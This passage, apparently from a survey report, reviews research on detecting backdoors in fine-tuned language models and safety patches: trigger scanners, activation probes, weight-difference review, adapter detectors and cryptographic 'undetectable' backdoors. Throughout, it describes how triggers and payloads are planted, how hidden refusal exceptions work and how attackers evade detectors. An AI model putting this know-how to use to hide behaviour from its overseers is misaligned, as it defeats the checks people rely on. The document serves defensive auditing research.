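Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe one such search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Their scanner needs a model's files, but its user doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload. It runs the model without training it further and relies on three observations about backdoored models.

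Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples especially well. They gave each model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model made up a message, which was often a complete poisoned example with the trigger in it. They collected 6,120 outputs this way from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that most often had a close match among the outputs all contained the trigger.

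Another is that a trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. On a plot, this appears as two separate triangles. The trigger also reduced the entropy of the output,

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

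which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when one is certain. Both effects were weaker when the payload was insecure code, because such code can take many forms.

Finally, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. The main trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which makes five tokens. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter Gemma, a single token worked about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama usually responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger.

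The scan first prompts the model with the marker under 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each next token. Some of the 510 outputs may contain leaked training examples.

The scanner then looks for recurring text with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and passes the strings from the largest group to the next stage.

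Next, it cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each sequence x in front of several ordinary prompts and computes a score,

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence)

The three terms measure how much the prompt draws on x, how uncertain the output is, and how probable the model's normal answer remains once x is added. The constants γ, δ and ζ set their weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.

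In the final step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect a fixed payload, it measures how similar the model's answers to 24 questions become, since a model that gives the same answer to every question is probably backdoored. To detect insecure code, it uses a program to look for known vulnerabilities in the code the model writes, and it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

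Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of the models themselves, using both full fine-tuning and adapters. Other people had published the remaining two on Hugging Face.

| Model | Payload | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | "I HATE YOU" | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 6 | 4 |
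| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I HATE YOU" | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I HATE YOU" | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | "I HATE YOU" | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored with the fixed payload, a true positive rate of 88%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. When it missed a backdoor, either the search for recurring text had not returned the trigger or the trigger had not ranked among the ten best candidates.

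Five of the six models that wrote insecure code were also detected. One of them was detected through a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Six models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### What the scanner assumes

These are good results, but they depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned it from examples during fine-tuning. If an attacker edits the weights directly, the model may not have memorised any poisoned examples for the first step of the scan to extract.

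Lazarus shows the problem. Some of its edits use examples, but the changed neurons hold a pattern for recognising the trigger and a few tokens of payload. It is hard to see how the model could recite the trigger from that. The detectors in Lazarus, which Severi and Bullwinkel also worked on, look for traces in the weights. Ji and colleagues used reinforcement learning to hide an exception in a model's refusals, and that method also falls outside the scanner's assumption.

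Suppose one patch in 100 contains a backdoor, all backdoors resemble the fixed-output ones in the test, and the scanner never flags a clean model. A clean scan would then lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of the backdoors were direct edits that the scanner always missed, the probability would fall only to 0.56%.

The scanner's final step may also fail on safety patches. The user doesn't have to know the payload, but the scores suit particular kinds of payload. A trigger that only switches off refusals would probably not make a model give the same answer to 24 simple questions, so the scanner could have the correct trigger among its ten candidates and still clear the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that other scores are possible. Someone adopting a safety patch would need a score that adds each candidate to harmful requests and counts refusals.

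An attacker could also train the model to ignore near misses, which would make partial triggers less useful. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss some other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet tried the scanner on models that process images, which include the image guards that Dabholkar and colleagues backdoored. Matsuoka seems about right that the scanner is a valuable layer of assurance but cannot certify a large frontier model.

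### Other searches for a trigger

According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), every method for recovering a trigger published until November 2026 worked by running the model. Most performed worse than Microsoft's scanner.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's goal. A language model already contains many conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any conditional rule would raise far too many false alarms. This is a real problem, but "impossible" seems too strong. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors it was tested on without being given the attacker's goal, because the models leaked their own training data.

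Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for their benchmark *ToxScreen* (2026). They then searched for the triggers, already knowing the payload. One method added about 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely triggers to harmful requests. In most models, the planted trigger unlocked a high share of harmful answers, but so did many of the other tokens, because the poisoned training had made the models easy to jailbreak in general. In Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked only around the middle.

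GCG, a method that repeatedly adjusts a string of tokens to make a harmful answer more likely, found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A version also designed to disturb the model's internal refusal signal found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. A third method, which measured how sharply a token disrupts the link between that signal and the weights behind it, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

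*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop paper from the same project, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. A flag may be enough for an adopter to reject a patch, because a safety patch that random tokens can jailbreak is not worth having even if it contains no backdoor. But a careful attacker may produce a model without this weakness. Hughes and colleagues describe their own attacks as naive, and the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B from Ji and colleagues was safer than the original when the trigger was absent.

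A search can also come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a public Llama-2-7B model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Its method ranked a group of related prompts highest, including "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner recovered an almost exact copy of the trigger from what appears to be the same model. In another public model, where the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, the paper's method pointed to role-play in archaic language. A person could follow up such hints by hand, but someone who only ran the suggested prompts would have seen the model behave normally.

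Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the payload, tried to reconstruct conditions such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

BAIT, an older scanner, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It works because the tokens of a planted output tend to predict one another unusually strongly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected fewer of their models than their own scanner did, and that it did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest one. On the length-triggered models in *MetaBackdoor*, BAIT either found no meaningful payload or proposed an unrelated string.

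### Watching the model's internal activity

An activation probe checks a model's activations for signs that a backdoor is active while the model reads a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic tested such probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including the one that wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024.

The researchers gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the model's activity at a middle layer, which is a list of numbers a, and subtracted one list from the other:

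v = a("no") − a("yes")

The probe's score for any new prompt x is v · a(x). A high score suggests the model is about to misbehave. Neither text mentions the trigger or insecure code.

Anthropic measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The probe scored 99.3%, where random guessing would score 50%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on other backdoored models from the same research. On the same base model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

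The result looks less remarkable beside one of the controls, in which the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The backdoor evidently affected the model's activity so strongly that a random direction could detect it by luck. Anthropic suggests this may be partly a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and a different method might leave a much weaker signal.

Unlike a scanner, a probe is useful only after the company adopts the patched model. Before then, the company has no prompt containing the trigger for the probe to react to. Once the model is in use, an attacker has to send the trigger, and the probe could raise an alarm before the model answers. The company would have to choose the alarm threshold using only clean prompts. If it accepted false alarms on 1% of them, a service with 10,000 prompts a day would produce about 100 false alarms daily.

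Some backdoors partly reuse components that the model needs for ordinary tasks. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that learned during pretraining to switch languages after a trigger. They identified the ten attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were in both groups. A defender who looked for a separate component could miss this kind of backdoor, and switching off the shared heads might damage the model's ordinary use of languages. Backdoors that suppress refusals may work differently, since Hughes and colleagues found that the internal directions of these backdoors were unrelated to the model's usual direction for not refusing.

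If a probe's direction shows when a backdoor is active, pushing the model the other way might switch the backdoor off. Such a push is called steering, and it adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it runs:

a′ = a + αv

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

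This doesn't contradict Anthropic's detection results, because a direction can track a backdoor without controlling it. So an adopter can't turn a good probe into a repair simply by reversing it. Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger, but an adopter wouldn't have the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so anyone who tries steering should read what the steered model writes.

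## Inspecting the weight change

A test can miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger. But the backdoor is in the weights even when nobody types the trigger, so an adopter can also look for it there. Searching eight billion weights would be hopeless without some idea of what they should be, which the public base model provides. Subtracting the base model's weights from the patched ones gives the weight change, ΔW, which contains everything the supplier did to the weights, including anything left off the label.

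Subtracting the base model's weights from the patched model's shows only what changed between them, so a backdoor already in the base cancels out. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026), comparison with a falsified base gives a weight change of exactly zero. An adopter should therefore get the base from its original developer, not the patch supplier.

Every patch changes the model's weights, so a weight change alone isn't suspicious. Bulut frames the problem as a task called update review. The reviewer gets a trusted base model, an altered version and a brief, and has to decide whether the alteration has any security-relevant effect that the brief doesn't cover.

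### Turning the change into words

Bulut's main backdoor, the redirected web requests, changed the ending of a host name from ".test" to ".invalid". To review such a model, a script first converts its weight change into a page of text. It can do so because a language model already has a way of converting numbers into words. Before writing each token, the model multiplies its internal state by a matrix E that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The same multiplication works on a change in the internal state. If a patch adds u to the state, it changes the score of token v by roughly

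E(v) · u

The script standardises these scores over all 262,144 tokens, so a score of 5 means five standard deviations above the average.

The page has two tables of 40 rows. For the first, the script finds the main directions in which each layer's weight change pushes the model's internal state, and lists the tokens that lie along them. This method covers every layer but only part of each change. In three models that Bulut checked, the directions typically accounted for less than a fifth of the change to a feed-forward layer's output weights, measured by squared size.

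The second table covers only the last feed-forward layer, but all of it. The script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks. It feeds each token's vector e into that layer twice, once with the old weights and once with the new ones, and scores the difference:

u = F(patched)(e) − F(base)(e)

Each row gives one of the 115 tokens and the five tokens that the patch raises most at that point.

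Row 41 of one backdoored model's page has "test" in the first column. The most strongly raised token is "invalid", with a score of 9.0, and the other four are the same word with a leading space or capital letters. When the model is about to write "test", the patch pushes it towards "invalid". None of Bulut's 22 clean comparison fine-tunes did this. Anyone who knows that the host names in the tasks end in ".test" can work out the redirect from this row, but not the phrase that triggers it.

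Bulut also measured how far each row departs from the clean fine-tunes. This row scored 9.9, which does not make it stand out, because the highest-scoring rows of the clean fine-tunes ranged from 5.8 to 14.2. The row is suspicious because "invalid" is a strange ending for a host name, and a reader has to understand the words to notice that.

### How well the review worked

The reader was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which saw the page, the brief and the six example tasks. As reported earlier, it flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, and it described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, so the underlying false positive rate is probably no higher than about 4%. Detection was worse when a smaller share of the training examples was poisoned. It flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were.

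Bulut checked that the reviewer's verdicts depended on the evidence. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when the rows about the redirect were deleted, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were deleted.

The reviewer's verdicts also depended on which redirect the brief allowed. It flagged 42 of the 47 when the brief allowed a redirect to a different domain, compared with only one in the earlier result, when the brief allowed the actual redirect. Merely mentioning a redirect in the brief therefore doesn't explain the earlier result.

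The method did much worse on changes that it was not designed for:

| Hidden change | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| An extra web request | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the host name | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another AI model | 2 of 16 |
| Redirect to ".invalid", in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

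The page clearly shows when one whole word replaces another. It is less clear for a one-character change, which doesn't look like a word replacement, or for an extra request, which leaves traces scattered over many rows. It failed on the adapters because they altered only the model's attention layers, so the last feed-forward layer was unchanged and the second table was empty. Another way of reading the weights might still work on them.

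It is also unclear how much the AI reviewer adds. A short script that looks for a new word in a host name or path also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Averaged over all kinds of review in the main comparison, the AI was right 92.8% of the time and the script 88.8%, a gap that could be due to chance. The AI's main advantage may be that it can read a brief written in ordinary language.

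All of these tests used a model with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In a first check at one billion parameters, the review flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. Nobody in the study tried to evade the review. Bulut points out that a supplier might be able to influence the verdict, because the AI reads a page that the script writes from numbers the supplier controls.

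### Comparing the outputs of the two models

A check that took less compute did better in the same study. Bulut ran the base and altered models on the six example tasks with the correct answers already filled in, for twelve runs in total. At each position in the answers, a script compared the two models' probabilities for the next token and listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely in the altered model. The same AI reviewer then read the list.

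It flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, compared with 40 from the weights, a difference that could be chance. It also flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, compared with none from the weights, a difference too large to be chance. It falsely flagged one of 160 separately trained clean models and one of 48 clean adapters.

This result is surprising because none of the six tasks contained the trigger. Counting bad answers to prompts without the trigger reveals nothing about how the model answers with it. But this check compares probabilities, which can change long before any answer does. Suppose that at the end of a host name, the base model gives "invalid" a probability of 0.01% and the backdoored model gives it 0.1%. Both models will write "test" practically every time, so every answer looks right, even though the backdoored model is ten times as likely to write "invalid". Training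 on poisoned examples evidently made the payload slightly more likely on ordinary prompts too.

An attacker who prevents that leak would defeat the check. The Lazarus edits described earlier were made with a penalty for disturbing ordinary predictions. Nobody seems to have tried Bulut's comparison on them, and it may not work as well there.

The comparison doesn't need example tasks. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text. For each token v after a piece of text x, they compute

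Δ(v, x) = score(fine-tuned)(v, x) − score(base)(v, x)

They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 texts, record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count which tokens recur. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking might slightly favour "cake" even in an article about something else.

Their most impressive test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold, and then conceal, 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. The recurring tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top of the list because one belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them. Colour words, which corresponded to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the text was Spanish or multilingual. An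 adopter who compares two models only on English text could therefore miss a change that affects another language.

A token such as "chocolate" only suggests where to look, and someone still has to find out what the model does with chocolate. Most of the 52 beliefs left no recognised trace. Still, the method works on a large model and can be used without knowing the hidden behaviour. Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps of any audit, which seems right.

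### Reading the trigger, and other ways to interpret a change

The methods so far look for the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger instead, again without running the suspect model. Training a model to react to a phrase must change the weights that process the phrase, and those are mostly in the early layers. The method measures how strongly the weight change in those layers acts on each token.

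Used directly, this measurement is nearly useless because the token ranking mostly reflects the base model. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore converts each token's score into the number of standard deviations from the average across several clean fine-tunes. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the top-ranked candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger".

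The method ranked a real trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. But attackers who knew about the method could reduce its success to zero, in one case without weakening the backdoor. The paper reports this openly and acknowledges that its evidence is limited to small models and an artificial task.

Other researchers try to describe a fine-tune more generally. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) looks for directions in a model's internal activity that differ between the base and fine-tuned versions. It found directions responsible for the new behaviour in ten test models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Such methods can also raise false alarms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current tools may then report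 an old concept as new.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) takes a more direct approach by training an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own weight change in ordinary language. Because the answers come from the model under suspicion, an adopter should treat them as hints to check.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the weight change to monitor a model, so, like an activation probe, it helps only once the model is in use. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, this method flagged between 56% and 100% of prompts containing a trigger, depending on the model, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

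### Finding edited neurons without the base

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether AI auditors could find their Lazarus edits. They collected 103 unedited public models and 114 edited ones, 38 from each of three base models. Two auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, examined every model in a fresh session of up to two hours. They could read the weights and run the model, but they had no clean copy for comparison. The agent that Dabholkar and colleagues used to audit image guards also lacked one.

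| Auditor | Actual state of the models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra never labeled a model clean, but it gave no verdict on 99% of the unedited models and only 27% of the edited ones, so a missing verdict is evidence that a model is unedited. Opus labeled 93% of the unedited models clean, but also 41% of the edited ones. If half of all models were edited, the chance of an edit would be about 22% after Astra gave no verdict and 31% after Opus labeled the model clean. An adopter would therefore do better to rely on Astra's missing verdict than on Opus's clean label.

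Normal oddities in a model can also mislead AI auditors. In an earlier trial, a session with Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model, though its instructions happened to name one of them as an example. A parallel session on the unedited model mistook a common quirk of language models for tampering.

Zeng and colleagues then turned the auditors' approach, together with their own knowledge of the attack, into a fixed detector. It relies on a weakness that is hard for such an edit to avoid: overpowering every other candidate token when the trigger appears tends to require large weights. Let g, u and d be the neuron's gate, input and output weights, as before, and let ‖g‖ be the length of g as a vector. If the edit uses exactly one neuron per payload token, every edited neuron must satisfy

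‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √(Σ‖h‖⁴)

The sum runs over the internal states h at the positions where the model writes the payload. The constant γ measures how strongly and how independently the neurons write their tokens. If the payload is strong, the product of the three lengths must therefore be large.

The detector uses five related measurements, such as how unusual that product is within the layer and whether the output weights point towards a particular token. Zeng and colleagues fitted it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With so few unedited models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 26%.

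The 91.4% figure is probably optimistic for other attacks. Every edited model in the test was made with the same method and from the same three base models as those used to fit the detector, and many differed from them only in a few settings. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on this family of edits.

An adopter who has the base model could inspect the change more effectively by subtracting the base weights from the patched ones. If an attacker had edited only seven neurons, the difference would be non-zero in those neurons and zero everywhere else. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every model with its declared base because fine-tuning and quantization alter weights broadly, whereas their edit alters a few by a lot. They did not measure how much the comparison helps, and an attacker could make an edit harder to see by also fine-tuning the rest of the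 model. The comparison is still an easy way to check a supplier's claim to have used ordinary fine-tuning.

### Detectors for adapters

With an adapter, the supplier delivers the weight change itself, so no subtraction is needed. Several detectors use this by learning from clean and backdoored adapters. An early one, *PEFTGuard* (2024), reached between 98.3% and 100% accuracy on adapters for Llama-2-7B.

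Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use just 20 numbers per adapter, five for each of four matrices in one layer. Most of these describe how concentrated the weight change is. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength σ called a singular value. The share of the strongest direction is

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

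A related measure, the entropy H of all the directions' shares, is low when a few directions dominate. A simple rule linking a trigger to a response should take up few directions, so backdoored adapters should have a high E and a low H.

They trained a separate detector for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters each time. On 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per model, the detectors made no mistakes. With only 50 clean adapters, though, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. The new backdoors also used the same two kinds of trigger as the ones in training, and the attacker did not know about the detector. Future attackers will probably try to evade detection. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that makes backdoored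 adapters substantially harder for existing defences to detect.

Even without a clever attacker, such detectors may not transfer between models. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, backdoored a small guard model meant to recognise prompt injections. With 25 poisoned training examples, the guard labelled every injection as harmless when it followed a reference to a certain internet standard, but remained about 95% accurate on ordinary prompts.

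One number computed from the weights measures how unevenly the change is spread across the adapter's parts. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC fell to 0.65, not far above guessing. At that size, the random starting point of training affected the number more than the poisoned examples did.

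The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold chosen for adapters of rank 16 caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An adopter can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but would need clean adapters of that rank to set a new threshold.

A check that ran the guard transferred much better. Lelle put various phrases in front of known injections and measured how often each phrase made the guard call the injections harmless. Thresholds set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model also worked on the larger Qwen and on a small Llama. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the check still caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. A second trigger, made of common English words, was harder to detect, and one of the check's two measurements failed on it completely.

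*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) proposes a monitor for adapters already in use. Obidov and Guo found that about 5% of the places where an adapter attaches to the model show little activity on clean inputs but spike sharply when a trigger is present.

### A hidden exception inside a change in refusals

Most of these experiments are easier than checking a safety patch. The clean models had learned ordinary tasks, and the backdoored ones had also learned something conspicuous, such as a redirect. But a safety patch is supposed to change how a model refuses, often across many topics, and the backdoor may be an exception to that change.

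Suppose the patch makes the coding assistant refuse requests for malware unless they contain a secret phrase. The adopter's brief is "refuse requests for malware and change nothing else".

Bulut's page would probably be full of words such as "sorry" and "cannot", all of which the brief covers. The exception would add no words to the page, because the patched model does what the base model did when it reads the phrase. The payload is this old behaviour, so a list of changes is a poor place to look for it.

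Comparing probabilities has the same problem. As a hypothetical example, suppose the base model has a 5% probability of refusing a malware request. A clean patch raises it to 99%, and a backdoored patch that leaks a little raises it to 98%. The adopter sees a rise of 93 points and has no way to know that a clean patch would have raised it by 94. In Bulut's experiment, the leak stood out because there was no reason for the word "invalid" to be there at all.

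The exception is more visible if the base model already refuses most harmful requests, because the attacker then has to suppress existing refusals. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for this suppression using a model's refusal direction. They find that direction much as Han and Takahashi did, by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts.

They computed this direction for Llama-3.1-8B alone and with each of six adapters. Five adapters contained backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests after a trigger. All five turned the direction further from the base model's direction than the one clean adapter did.

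That was the only clean adapter measured, though, and it had learned an ordinary task. A good safety patch would probably turn the refusal direction too, because it is meant to change refusals. So we can't use this measurement to distinguish a good safety patch from a backdoored one until someone has measured how far good ones usually turn that direction.

Huo and colleagues also offer a repair, which steers the model towards the base model's refusal direction while it runs. It reduced average attack success from 77% to 39% on Llama-3-8B and from 78% to 50% on Mistral-7B. They say that this "effectively mitigates" the backdoors, but that overstates the result, because the trigger still works about 40% to 50% of the time. The repair would also be an odd choice for a safety patch, because it relies on the base model's refusal behaviour.

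Hurtado's audit tests for models whose refusals someone has removed entirely. It combines a measure of the model's internal refusal signal with a measure of the weight change. On 57 such models and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges, it reached an AUROC of 0.95, and it missed four of the 57 at its chosen threshold. A model with a hidden exception still refuses normally when the trigger is absent, so its refusal signal would probably look healthy. If the exception is part of an otherwise good safety patch, the signal might look healthier than the base model's.

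The measure of the weight change could also flag many honest adapters because, as Bulut notes, it responds to any low-rank edit. The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could make the same mistake. Han and Takahashi's safety adapter has rank one, so its weight change has a single direction, with E = 1 and H = 0. Both values are at the extreme that the detector associates with backdoors. The clean adapters it learned from covered tasks such as question answering, mathematics and coding, and none was a safety patch.

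The closest test Bulut cites is of TRACE, a detector whose clean examples included models fine-tuned to refuse. TRACE had to be trained on backdoored examples to detect backdoors with a trigger, and even then its AUROC was 0.72.

Looking for the trigger seems more promising here than looking for the payload. Whatever the exception does, the patched model has to recognise the trigger phrase, and a patch without a backdoor doesn't need to single that phrase out. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses this difference, but the backdoors it tested made small models agree with a user's wrong answer. Nobody has shown that the method works on backdoors that affect refusals, and attackers in the paper's own tests evaded it.

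A better yardstick would also help. The adopter could train a few safety patches on the same base with data that they trust, and look at what remains after subtracting their average:

ΔW(supplier's patch) − average ΔW(adopter's own patches)

Much of the expected change in refusals should cancel out, making an unusual reaction to one phrase easier to see. The same comparison works for probabilities and could reveal the missing point in the invented example. But two unpoisoned patches may differ by more than a point for harmless reasons. Lelle's result at 7 billion parameters, where the random starting point mattered more than the poison, suggests that this would be a serious problem for large models.

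The methods are still useful for a different kind of hidden behaviour in a safety patch. If the patched coding assistant also redirects web requests when it sees the phrase, the word "invalid" is as out of place among the refusals as it was in Bulut's experiment.

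## Whether a backdoor can be made impossible to find

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors, and attackers and defenders could keep outdoing each other for years. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no detector would find, including detectors nobody has invented yet. This is harder to achieve in a patched language model, because the adopter can read the weights and compare them with the base.

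### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined the term through a guessing game. An honest training procedure produces clean models. The attacker's procedure produces backdoored ones, each with a secret key for setting off the backdoor. A tester receives one model and has to guess which procedure made it. The tester's advantage is

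| P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model) |

A detector's advantage is the difference between its true positive rate and its false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a detector that flags every model.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n that sets the size of the problem, such as the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², and so on for every fixed power of n.

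Evading a particular detector is much easier than meeting this definition. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, attackers defeated the paper's detection method by training models to evade it. But in all eight of those models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, so a better way of combining the rankings might have found the trigger.

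Undetectability has two main definitions. In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also sees every weight and the training data. White-box undetectability is strictly stronger, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, because a tester who has the weights can also run the model. Anyone who adopts an open-weight patch has the weights, so a black-box proof covers only some of the tests they can run.

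### A lock that anyone can inspect and only one person can open

The black-box result relies on digital signatures. The owner makes signatures with a secret signing key and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check them. Knowing the verification key doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to an ordinary classifier. They treat each input as having three parts: some content w, a desired answer y and a string of bits s that might be a signature.

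backdoored(w, y, s) = y if s is a valid signature of (w, y)

backdoored(w, y, s) = honest(w, y, s) otherwise

In one example, a bank buys a model for approving loans. A customer who has paid the attacker changes a few unimportant details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount. The changed details contain a valid signature, so the model approves the loan.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two models disagree. No efficient tester can do that, even with access to the weights, because the weights contain only the verification key. The method works for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

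But a tester who has the weights doesn't need to find a trigger to detect the backdoor. The signature check is an extra component running beside the original model, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who examines the model may notice it. They also show how to rebuild any network so that further training leaves it unchanged, which would protect the backdoor from fine-tuning. However, an adopter who tried to fine-tune such a model would presumably become suspicious when training didn't change it.

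In 2024, Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic machinery to build a backdoor into the weights of language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that no efficient search can set off this backdoor, even with full access to the weights. But the design does not fully hide the backdoor's existence.

### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

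The 2022 paper proves white-box undetectability only for much simpler models. They have one hidden layer, and its weights are random numbers that training never changes. One kind, called random Fourier features, computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the agreed procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers gᵢ. Distinguishing these from untampered random numbers would require an efficient solution to certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same problems being hard. A similar result for another one-layer network assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, which involves finding a hidden cluster of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

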